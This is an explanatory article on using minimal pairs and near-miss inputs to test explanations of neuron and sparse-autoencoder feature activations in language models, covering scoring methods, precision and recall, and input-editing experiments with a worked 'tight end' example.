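# Minimal pairs and near-miss examples for testing when a neuron or feature activates

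## Neurons, features and the examples used to describe them

Minimal pairs and near misses are test inputs for working out what makes a part of a neural network activate. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, usually describe such a part by collecting inputs that activate it strongly and looking for what those inputs share. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one respect, so comparing them shows whether that difference changes the activation. A near miss is an input that resembles the activating ones but does not activate the part. Both help researchers find where a description stops being true, which they cannot do with activating inputs alone.

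### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Most of the neurons that researchers study are in a block of each layer called the MLP, or feed-forward network. Each of these neurons multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. This produces one number per token, called the neuron's activation. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as activated when its activation is positive.

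Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition. A network with more concepts to represent than neurons can give each concept its own combination of neurons, provided that few concepts come up at once. Each neuron then takes part in many combinations.

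Bricken and colleagues also gave a toy example in which a mixed neuron gives a lower loss without any superposition. A model has one on/off neuron and sees four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron activates only on A, the model must split its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it activates on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.7. Training to reduce the loss therefore favors the mixed neuron.

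Their remedy was to look for better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few active directions out of many thousands:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of activations for one token and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that feature's activation. The encoder half of the SAE computes the activations:

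$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $\mathbf{b}_d$, multiplies by the weight matrix $W_e$ to get one weighted sum per feature, and adds a constant for each feature from $\mathbf{b}_e$. The activation function, ReLU, then replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive results unchanged. A feature is therefore off exactly when the result before ReLU is zero or negative. Neurons in many current models use smoother functions that almost never output exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for them. Training penalizes the SAE for reconstructing $\mathbf{x}$ badly and for the total size of the feature activations, and the second penalty pushes most activations to zero on any given token.

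Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and learned between 512 and 131,072 features at a time. They took no position on whether models are really built out of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact.

Two publications in late 2026 reopened the debate over interpreting individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in one language model have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Minimal pairs and near misses work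 the same way for neurons and features, because they require only an activation for each input.

An activating example is an input on which the neuron or feature's activation exceeds a chosen threshold, and the threshold can change what counts as a near miss. One neuron that Cammarata describes activates strongly on the Titanic and weakly on sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. A story about another steamship is an activating example if the threshold is low, but a near miss if it is high.

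### Feature displays and automatic explanations

A typical feature display consists mainly of short texts on which the feature activates, often sorted by activation strength, with the activating tokens highlighted. It usually also lists the next tokens that the feature makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues published such displays for every feature in 90 SAEs. A July 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives three sample texts, with "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" highlighted. The labels "clichés" and "informal phrases" fit these texts about as well as "idioms", the label most people would choose.

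An explanation is a short text describing what a feature responds to. SAEs can have millions of features, too many for people to explain by hand, so researchers use language models to write the explanations. Feldhus and Kopf trace this method to a 2023 project in which Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older language model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source version for SAE features, which has three stages.

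1. **Collect.** They ran the model over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature activated.
2. **Explain.** A language model saw 32-token snippets with the activating tokens marked and the activation strengths listed, and wrote an explanation.
3. **Score.** Another language model read the explanation and tried to predict the feature's behavior on further texts.

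EleutherAI estimated that this would cost about $1,300 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features using an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. But it can only use examples that appear in the text sample. In one large SAE for the model Gemma 2 9b, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the features activated no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and that 15% never activated. This was partly due to the choice of text, since only 1% never activated on a sample closer to the SAE's training data.

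### Detection and simulation scoring

In detection scoring, a language model receives an explanation and several texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues give the example explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The scorer receives a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski, one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* and one about eligibility for ads, and should select only the first. EleutherAI's version used fifty activating texts per feature, spread evenly over ten bands of activation strength, plus twenty random texts that did not activate the feature. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, so random guessing scores about 50%.

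Simulation scoring requires more detailed predictions. The language model uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that in the original project, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons got an explanation that scored 0.8 or higher. The method also needs much longer prompts, with about 24,000 tokens for five texts in EleutherAI's measurements, compared with under 800 for detection. To limit the number of texts, researchers usually mix the most strongly activating ones with random ones.

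The difficulty of either test depends on the silent texts. In the football example, an explanation that read only "sports" would have done as well as one that named the tight end, because neither silent sentence is about sports. The same caution applies to the best recent figures. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model given the paper's neuron descriptions could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate, but the comparison was with random text. A much harder case for a description of a tight-end neuron would be a passage about quarterbacks or running backs, which is a near miss, often called a hard negative in software and papers.

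### Precision, recall and their other names

EleutherAI treats an explanation as a classifier. In its example, a feature activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow.

Suppose a collection of text has 1,000 snippets containing "stop", of which 120 have it after "don't" and 80 after "won't", and the feature activates on exactly those 200. The broad explanation covers every snippet that activates the feature, but only a fifth of the 1,000 snippets it covers do so. The other 800 are near misses. The narrow explanation covers only the 120 snippets with "don't", all of which activate the feature, and leaves out the 80 with "won't". Those 80 are false alarms, meaning inputs outside the explanation that activate the feature anyway.

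Two pairs of terms are in use for these shares, depending on whether the writer is grading the explanation or the feature.

| Share | For the explanation | For the feature | "*stop*" | "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered by the explanation on which the feature activates | Precision | Sensitivity | 20% | 100% |
| Activating inputs that the explanation covers | Recall | Specificity | 100% | 60% |

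"Specificity" is easy to misread because it has two meanings. In interpretability, it is how often the stated concept is present when the feature is active, which is 60% for the narrow explanation. In statistics, it is how often the feature is inactive when the concept is absent, which is 800 of 880 snippets, or 91%. Adding ordinary text without the word "stop" raises the statistical figure toward 100% but leaves the 60% unchanged.

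Near misses help measure an explanation's precision, and false alarms help measure its recall. But a single near miss doesn't always refute an explanation, because a more specific feature sometimes activates in place of the general one (feature absorption).

### Where minimal pairs and near misses come from

Minimal pairs are a standard tool of linguistics. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound and mean different things, so "p" and "b" must count as separate sounds in English. A minimal pair for a feature is two texts that differ in one element and produce different activations. For the "stop" feature, one could compare "I won't stop" with "I will stop". If the feature activates only on the first, replacing "won't" with "will" made the difference, but either the negation or the contraction could be responsible. Testing "I will not stop" would help to separate the two.

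The term "near miss" goes back to Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), about a program that learned concepts from scenes of children's building blocks. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes how the program learned what an arch is. It turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting another. The first scene was an arch, and the program stored its description. The second looked the same except that the two uprights touched, and the teacher labeled it "not an arch", so the program marked contact between the uprights as forbidden. In the third scene, also not an arch, the uprights no longer supported the top block, so the program marked support as required. The fourth was an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, so the program broadened its description of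 the top block to "prism", the smallest category it knew that contained both shapes. After these four scenes, the program defined an arch as two upright blocks that do not touch and that hold up a prism.

Forty years later, in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course, Winston told his students that examples always generalize and near misses always specialize. The same rule applies to revising an explanation of a feature. Another activating text can show that the explanation should be wider, as the wedge did, but only a text that doesn't activate the feature can show that it should be narrower.

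Winston's teacher knew what an arch was and picked scenes that differed from the program's current description in one kind of relation. But a researcher testing a feature doesn't know the concept in advance and has to run the model to learn whether an input activates the feature. Interpretability researchers also use "near miss" more loosely, for any input that resembles the activating ones but doesn't activate the feature, however many small differences there are. Winston's near misses are closer to the non-activating input in a minimal pair. Minsky and Papert warn that what the program learned depended heavily on which examples it got, their order, and which concepts it already had. Similarly, a researcher who has never thought of punctuation as a possible trigger is unlikely to build the pair that would reveal it.

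A third version comes from explainable AI, the effort to justify a model's individual decisions. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the term "pertinent negative" from medicine, where it means something that must be absent for the diagnosis to hold. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The method finds pertinent negatives for a neural network by searching for a small addition to the input that changes the network's answer, penalizing additions that make the input unrealistic. For a handwritten 3, it found a short horizontal line at the top that would have made the network read the digit as a 5. The missing line is the pertinent negative, and the 3 with the line added is the near miss.

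## What activating examples cannot show

Suppose a feature activates only on the phrase "tight end", and a researcher collects fifty texts that activate it. These texts fit the explanation "tight ends", but they also fit "American football positions", "American football" and "sports". Collecting more activating texts would not help, because any text that mentions a tight end also mentions a football position, so it is at least partly about football and sports.

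Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which a feature activates, and $E$ the set that an explanation covers. An activating example is evidence against the explanation only if it is outside $E$. If the explanation's only fault is that it is too broad, $E$ contains all of $A$, so no such example exists. The only evidence against it is an input in $E$ but outside $A$, where the explanation applies but the feature does not activate.

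Non-activating inputs rule out more explanations when they are more similar to the activating ones. A non-activating text about mortgage rates is compatible with all four explanations, and one about tennis rules out only "sports". But one about a quarterback rules out "sports", "American football" and "American football positions".

Activating examples can't logically rule out a broader explanation, but they do provide some statistical evidence about breadth. Suppose tight ends make up a tenth of all mentions of football positions. If the feature activated on every position, the chance that five randomly chosen activating texts would all be about tight ends is one in 100,000, so seeing five such texts would be reason to doubt the broader explanation. However, this reasoning requires a fair sample of the feature's activations. The strongest activations aren't a fair sample, because a feature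 might activate strongly on tight ends and weakly on other positions. Detection scoring also doesn't use this evidence. For activating texts, it checks only whether the explanation covers them, and "sports" covers every text about tight ends.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warned in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that easily recognized patterns in activating texts can create an "illusion" of interpretability. EleutherAI took its "stop" example from this paper, where Gao and colleagues note that the overly broad explanation still gets a high simulation score. They expected such failures to get worse in larger SAEs, whose features are sparser and more specific. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) also report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic explanations tend to be too broad.

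### The four possible outcomes

Testing an explanation on an input has four possible outcomes:

| | Feature activates | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation covers the input | *a*: They agree, but every broader explanation agrees too. | *b*: The explanation is too broad, or the feature fails to activate on a relevant input. |
| Explanation does not cover the input | *c*: This is a false alarm. The explanation is too narrow, or the feature also responds to something else. | *d*: They agree. This is informative only if the input resembles the activating ones. |

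If the letters stand for the number of inputs in each cell, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+b} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{a}{a+c}$$

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definitions. It treats an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the texts the explanation describes. Inputs in *b* contradict the "all", and inputs in *c* contradict the "only". Neither formula includes *d*, where nearly all ordinary text belongs.

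Which cell a near miss belongs in depends on the explanation being tested. If a text about a quarterback doesn't activate the feature, it belongs in *b* for the explanation "American football positions" and counts against it, but the same text belongs in *d* for "tight ends" and supports that explanation.

An input in *b* doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points out that neurons are part of the model, so a test on neurons measures only how well the explanation fits. But SAE features are learned approximations, and a feature may fail to activate on a relevant input because the SAE is imperfect.

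Precision and recall swap if we treat the feature, instead of the explanation, as the classifier. As a detector of football positions, the feature has a precision of *a*/(*a*+*c*), which is the explanation's recall, and a recall of *a*/(*a*+*b*), which is the explanation's precision. False positives and false negatives swap too. Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as the classifier, so a false positive (their "Type I error") is an input in *b*. When the feature is the classifier, a false positive is an input in *c*. The term "false alarm" fits this second usage.

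Filling in the table also requires deciding what the explanation covers, which can be hard. Huang and colleagues note that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. The tight-end example in the detection prompt of Paulo and colleagues is also ambiguous, because its explanation mentions football positions in general and then "specifically the tight end position". One text mentions a defensive end, and another mentions a tackle and a guard. The model answer counts only the second as a match. But both should match if the explanation covers all positions, and neither should if it covers only tight ends.

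### Why random texts miss the problem

Invented numbers for the tight-end feature show how large the effect can be. Suppose the feature activates on 1 context in 100,000, and the explanation is "American football positions". Other positions appear in another 9 contexts in 100,000. In 10 million contexts, 100 activate the feature, 900 fit the explanation without activating the feature, and the other 9,999,000 do neither. The explanation has 100% recall and 10% precision.

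Suppose a judge who applies explanations literally and without error takes two detection tests. Both use fifty activating texts. The first adds fifty random non-activating texts, and the second adds fifty near misses that name other positions.

| Explanation | Score with random texts | Score with near misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tight ends" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "American football positions" | About 100% | 50% | 10% |

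The chance that any of the fifty random texts names another position is about 0.45%, so the first test almost never distinguishes the two explanations. In the second test, the judge correctly accepts all fifty activating texts but wrongly accepts all fifty near misses, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Using only random texts, a researcher would need about 33,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one that exposes the error.

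Huang and colleagues made a similar calculation for the simulation scores from the 2023 GPT-2 XL project. Each score came from ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If a share $p$ of texts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that all five random texts lack it is $(1-p)^5$. The chance of catching the error is therefore

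$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

for small $p$. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching the error. Otherwise the explanation can get a perfect score, even though its precision is only 50% if the two years are equally common. Huang and colleagues instead sampled texts that fit the explanation, and found an average precision of 0.64 for real neuron explanations that had scored at least 0.8.

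The formula also helps explain why the problem gets worse as features become more specific. The texts most easily confused with the activating ones tend to become rarer too, and the chance of randomly sampling one falls in proportion. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. A random non-activating text is unlikely to contain the word that activates a given feature, so it usually can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts.

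Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the difference on real features, taking 100 at random from an SAE for each of eight models. One language model wrote explanations of the features, and another judged which texts activated them. The non-activating texts were either random or harder ones that activated a feature with a similar direction. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the judge rates an activating text above a non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.

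The harder texts lowered the average score for all eight models, by 0.08 to 0.16. Explanations for Gemma-2-9B scored higher than those for GPT-2 with random texts (0.833 and 0.753), but about the same with harder texts (0.675 and 0.677). When the two language models swapped roles, the scores fell for all eight models again, though by less. Part of the drop may come from the judge making more mistakes on difficult texts, and an explanation does not necessarily cover every text in the harder set. For these reasons the figures don't measure precision directly, but they do show that random texts make explanations look better than they are.

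Silent texts can also be too easy to identify because of how the software prepares them. In a variant of detection called fuzzing, the software marks some tokens in each text, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. By Chen's reconstruction, silent texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts had 1.9. A rule that counted marks and ignored the explanation reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the texts, although the rule needed to know how many marks the silent texts had in each run. Chen did not show that this made published rankings wrong, but a near miss should match the activating texts in format as well as content, or a judge could pass the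 test without using the explanation.

### Explanations based on the strongest activations

If the activating examples are all among the strongest, they can also hide the fact that an explanation is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations based on three samples of activating texts: the strongest, a random selection, and an even selection across bands of activation strength. They tested the explanations on more than 500 features, using 100 texts that did not activate each feature and 100 that did, ten from each tenth of the range of strengths.

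Explanations based on the strongest activations had lower detection scores on average. They did better on non-activating texts but worse on activating texts outside the top bands, especially the weakest. The other two methods gave very similar results to each other, and their accuracy fell less on weak activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest activations would not have shown this difference.

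For one feature, an explanation based on the strongest activations described buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects, and had a detection accuracy of 74%. An explanation based on the whole range of activations also mentioned "cushions", "buff" and the television character Buffy, and reached 93%. For another feature, the wider sample produced a worse explanation. The strongest activations led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers, with 89% accuracy, while the wider sample led to a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, with 54%.

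A researcher can find this kind of narrowness by collecting more activating examples, including weak ones, but more activating examples won't reveal that an explanation is too broad. Sampling more widely can even make explanations broader, and random texts that don't activate the feature then do little to check them. For instance, the 93% score for the buffer explanation is weak evidence that the feature activates on cushions. Testing some texts about cushions would show whether it does.

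### The case for random texts

Random texts remain common partly because a researcher can take them from the same corpus for every feature without searching. In 2024, Gao and colleagues called precision "extremely expensive" to evaluate when GPT-4 simulates the activations. Random texts also represent the chosen corpus, while a set of near misses depends on the person or program that selected it. Two research groups could therefore get different scores for the same explanation just because one looked harder for counterexamples.

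Near misses can also make a small error look large. Suppose the explanation "tight ends" is correct except that the feature doesn't activate when the phrase is in capital letters, which happens in 1 context in 10 million. The explanation's precision is 99%. If all fifty near misses in a test have the phrase in capitals, the explanation still scores 50%, the same as "American football positions" did with a precision of 10%. A score on near misses can show that an explanation fails on a certain kind of input, but it doesn't measure how often such input occurs.

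How much an explanation's breadth matters depends on how people use the explanation. Someone who sees that the tight-end feature is active and reads "American football positions" learns something vague but true. Recall matters most for that use, and testing on random texts does little harm. But someone who relies on the same feature to find mentions of football positions will miss 90% of them. That use requires precision, which random texts barely measure.

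van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, provide some support for random texts. They compared four scoring methods and found that detection, with the strongest activating texts and random silent ones, was the most stable. For the small model Pythia-160M, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Scores for individual features were much less reliable. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the activating texts, consistent differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores for that model, and 7% for a larger one. Scores of this kind are therefore more useful for describing a whole SAE than for deciding whether to trust one explanation.

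A researcher can estimate an explanation's precision by sampling the texts it covers in the proportions in which they naturally occur. For the tight-end feature, this means running the model on a random sample of texts that mention any football position. In a sample of 100, about ten would activate the feature, which gives an estimated precision of 10%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

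## Editing an input to switch a feature on or off

Suppose a feature activates on about one in ten texts that mention a football position. The texts differ in many ways besides the position they mention, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. A researcher can find out by changing one thing in one text and running the model again. Apart from tiny rounding differences, a language model produces the same activations every time it processes the same text, so any larger change must come from the edit. The researcher still doesn't know which aspect of the edit mattered, or whether the edit would have the same effect in other texts.

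### Choosing starting texts

The starting texts should cover the whole range of activation strengths, because the same edit can switch a feature off in one text and only weaken it in another. Suppose a feature's weighted sum before ReLU is 8 for one text and 1.5 for another, and an edit lowers both by 2. The first text still activates the feature, at 6, but the second no longer does, because its sum is now negative. Someone who edited only one of these texts might conclude that the feature needs the edited word or that it doesn't, depending on which text they chose.

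ReLU also hides how close a text came to activating the feature. Sums of −0.1 and −6 both become zero, but a small edit might switch the feature on in the first case. The sum before ReLU is worth recording if the software provides it.

Some of the starting texts should be ones that don't activate the feature, so that the researcher can try to switch it on. A word is necessary in a particular text if removing it switches the feature off, and sufficient if adding it switches the feature on. Token injection tests for sufficiency by inserting words associated with a feature into unrelated text.

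### Writing down the rival explanations

An edit is informative only if the explanations being compared predict different results. Researchers should write down the explanations and their predictions before running the model, because it is easy to adjust an explanation afterward to fit almost any result.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested several inputs to narrow down what a feature of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet responds to. The feature activated on a short Python function in which the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". It also activated on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not activate on the same misspelling in walking directions written in English ("turn rihgt"), so it was not responding to typos in general. It also activated on a division by zero and on an invalid input to a function, neither of which involved a typo. The researchers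 concluded that it responds to many kinds of errors in code.

The walking directions also helped rule out the possibility that the feature was responding only to the way the misspelled word was split into tokens. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, often break a misspelled word into unusual pieces. The misspelled word was the same in the code and in the directions, so those pieces alone can't explain the activation.

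Researchers tested a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge by changing the tokens while keeping the meaning. The feature still activated strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages.

### Changing one element

Substitution is usually the cleanest edit, because it can leave the number of tokens and their positions unchanged. Deletion and insertion shift every later token. Reordering keeps the words but changes which of them come before the activating token. Paraphrasing changes many words at once, which tests whether the feature responds to meaning or wording.

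*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for editing text to produce a chosen response inside a model, includes a task with a prompt for paraphrases at three levels. The first stays close to the original, the second keeps the key trigger words but changes the rest, and the third rewrites the text freely. If a feature stays on at the second level and goes off once the trigger words disappear, it probably depends more on those words than on the meaning.

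Linguists have developed useful conventions for building minimal pairs. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) describes pairs for training a program to recognize traits of a dialect. Each pair consists of a short example containing the trait and an altered version that lacks it where a speaker could have used it. The paper notes that this negative example is more informative than ordinary text that happens to lack the trait. Similarly, when testing a neuron or feature, the example meant not to activate it should remove the suspected trigger but keep everything around it.

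When a pattern depends on two words, it also helps to change each one in a separate pair. *BLiMP* (2019) contains 67 types of English minimal pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each type. Some types test whether a model assigns higher probability to sentences in which words such as "this" and "these" agree with the noun. Some of these pairs change the noun, and others change the word before it. For the phrase "tight end", a researcher could similarly replace "tight" in one pair and "end" in another.

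Someone other than the pairs' author should check them before the model is run. Annotators for *RuBLiMP* (2024), a collection of Russian minimal pairs, were instructed to reject any pair that is implausible, changes several parts of the sentence or fails to isolate the intended property.

### Adding a control edit

Almost any edit changes the activation slightly. To tell whether a change is meaningful, researchers need a control edit of the same kind and size that is irrelevant under all of the rival explanations. Suppose replacing "tight" switches the feature off in 14 of 20 starting texts. If replacing an unrelated adjective switches it off in only 1 of the 20, the difference is 65 percentage points. If the unrelated replacement switches it off in 10, most of the apparent effect is not specific to "tight".

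An exploratory project from an AI safety course shows why comparisons matter. It ran 111 sentences of the form "The dog is a mammal" through the language model Gemma 2 2B and recorded the five most active SAE features on each animal's name. The features came from GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs with automatic explanations. A search for words related to the animal classified most of the 555 explanations as irrelevant.

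But this doesn't show that most of the explanations are wrong. The search could miss relevant ones, such as an explanation about seafood dishes for the name of a fish. Many features also recurred across animals, so they may have been responding to something the sentences share. Comparing each sentence with one that names a different animal, or a tool instead of an animal, would separate features that respond to the animal from those that respond to the sentence pattern.

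### Where to read the activation

The most direct comparison is at the matched token, the same word in both versions of the text. If "end" activates the feature in the original, the researcher measures the activation on "end" again after the edit.

Most current language models compute the activations at each token from only that token and the ones before it, so an edit after the activating token can't affect the activation there. For this reason, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) removes all the sentences after the most strongly activating token before analyzing a neuron.

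A pair can test a feature's activation on a word only if the sentences differ at or before that word. "He grabbed the tight end by the jersey" is about football and "He grabbed the tight end of the rope" is not, but the activation on "end" must be identical because the sentences are the same up to that word. To test whether the feature needs a football context, the researcher has to put the context before the phrase.

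The same fact can be used to check the software. If changing a later word changes the activation on "end", either the software has a bug or the edit has changed how the tokenizer splits the text. For example, adding an "s" directly to "end" may produce a different token. The rule doesn't hold for models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides.

Researchers should also record the maximum activation over the whole text, because an edit can remove the matched token or move the activation elsewhere. Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that a feature for DNA sequences sometimes did not activate on the first few tokens of a sequence. In those cases, someone who checked only the first token would wrongly conclude that the feature did not respond to the sequence. However, the maximum can be higher in a longer text because the feature has more chances to activate for an unrelated reason.

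### What counts as "on"

The simplest rule is to count a feature as on whenever its activation is above zero. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) defines active SAE features this way. But many features activate weakly on inputs that fit their explanations poorly.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers measured the specificity of a feature that responds to Arabic script, which a program can easily recognize. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5.

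Abstract concepts are harder for a program to recognize. In 2024, researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the activating texts fit each feature's explanation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). They collected about 1,000 activations for each of four features. The strongest activations fit the explanations well, and weaker ones fit less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming the feature after the bridge, because most of the texts that activate it are unrelated to the bridge.

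The researchers suggested several possible reasons for weak activations, including related ideas, uncertainty in the model and flaws in the SAE. These are hard to tell apart using ratings, but editing the text can help. For example, if a text about Alcatraz, the former prison in San Francisco Bay, weakly activates the bridge feature, replacing "San Francisco" with "Boston" would show whether the city's name contributes to the activation.

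A second rule is to require an input's activation to reach a set fraction of the largest activation observed. This excludes weak activations, but the largest value depends on how much text the researcher has searched. Searching more text can only raise that value, so an input that previously counted as activating may no longer qualify.

A third option is to compare the activation with its value before the edit. Suppose the largest known activation is 10, and an edit lowers the activation from 6 to 4. The feature is now off if "on" means at least half the largest value, but its activation is still two-thirds of what it was before the edit.

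Top-K SAEs, such as those Hardy and Padó used for GPT-2, keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and set the others to zero, so an edit can also switch a feature off just by making other features stronger. For all these reasons, it is best to publish the activations themselves and check whether the conclusion depends on the threshold.

### An example with a "tight end" feature

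Imagine that a feature activates on the last word of "After the huddle, the coach spoke to the tight end", and that its largest known activation is 10. There are four rival explanations:

- the words "tight end" in any context
- tight ends, whatever the text calls them
- any football position
- the word "end" in a text about football

The activations in this table are invented.

| Edit | Text | On "end" | Maximum |
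|---|---|---|---|
| None | After the huddle, the coach spoke to the tight end. | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Control, one word | After the huddle, the coach **waved** to the tight end. | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Substitution | After the huddle, the coach spoke to the **defensive** end. | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion | The coach spoke to the tight end. | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Reordering | The coach spoke to the tight end after the huddle. | 6.5 | 6.5 |
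| Change of topic | After the **storm**, the **sailor clung** to the tight end. | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Control, three words | After the **timeout**, the **trainer walked** to the tight end. | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Paraphrase | After the huddle, the coach spoke to **Gronkowski**. | None | 0 |

Replacing "spoke" with "waved" lowers the activation by 0.2, which is a first estimate of how much an irrelevant change matters. Replacing "tight" with "defensive" switches the feature off. This is evidence against the last two explanations, because a defensive end is also a football position and the sentence still has the word "end" in a football context.

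Deleting "After the huddle" lowers the activation to 6.5. This is a larger drop than in the one-word control, so the opening words probably contribute to the activation. But the deletion also moves "end" closer to the start of the text, which might itself have an effect. Replacing the opening with "After the meeting" would remove the football reference without moving "end".

Moving "after the huddle" to the end of the sentence gives exactly the same activation as deleting it. A left-to-right model must produce this result because both texts begin with "The coach spoke to the tight end".

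The deletion left the word "coach" in place, so it doesn't show that the football context makes little difference. Changing the topic to a sailor in a storm lowers the activation to 1.2, 15% of its original value. This edit replaces three words, so the control also replaces three. It uses "timeout", "trainer" and "walked", which keep the sentence about sports, and the activation is 7.4. The number of changed words therefore doesn't explain the drop.

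The last text names the tight end Rob Gronkowski without using the phrase "tight end". It has no matched token to read, but the maximum activation anywhere in the text is zero, which counts against the second explanation. One name is weak evidence, because the model might not connect this player with his position in such a short text. Adding other names and the abbreviation "TE" would improve the test.

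None of the four explanations fits all the results. The best description so far is "the words *tight end* in a text about football", though whether that is too narrow depends partly on the threshold. If any positive activation counts, the sentence about the sailor still activates the feature, and the first explanation is not ruled out. If the feature has to reach half its original strength, that sentence is a near miss. It is rather odd, so the researcher should repeat the test with a more natural one, such as a sailor pulling on the tight end of a rope.

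### Automatic edits in Neuron to Graph

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of editing for every neuron in a small language model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. The program starts with texts that strongly activate a neuron and makes three kinds of edits.

1. **Deletion.** It removes everything before the most strongly activating token, then puts earlier tokens back one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value.
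2. **Masking.** It replaces each remaining token in turn with a special padding token and measures how much the activation falls.
3. **Substitution.** It replaces each important token with likely alternatives proposed by DistilBERT, a small language model that uses the words on both sides. It keeps a new text if the activation is still at least half of what it was.

The importance of a token is

$$I = 1-\frac{a_{\text{masked}}}{a}$$

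where $a$ is the activation before masking and $a_{\text{masked}}$ is the activation afterward. A token has an importance of 1 if masking it switches the neuron off, and 0 if masking makes no difference. By the same measure, the change of topic in the tight-end example has an importance of 0.85, and the deletion of the opening words has an importance of about 0.19.

The program combines the results into a graph of activating tokens and the earlier words they require, which can predict where the neuron will activate on new text. Foote and colleagues compared the graphs with two simpler predictors. One matched only tokens that had activated the neuron, and the other also required the five preceding tokens to match. A neuron counted as active if it reached half its largest known activation.

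| Predictor | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating token only | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Neuron graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
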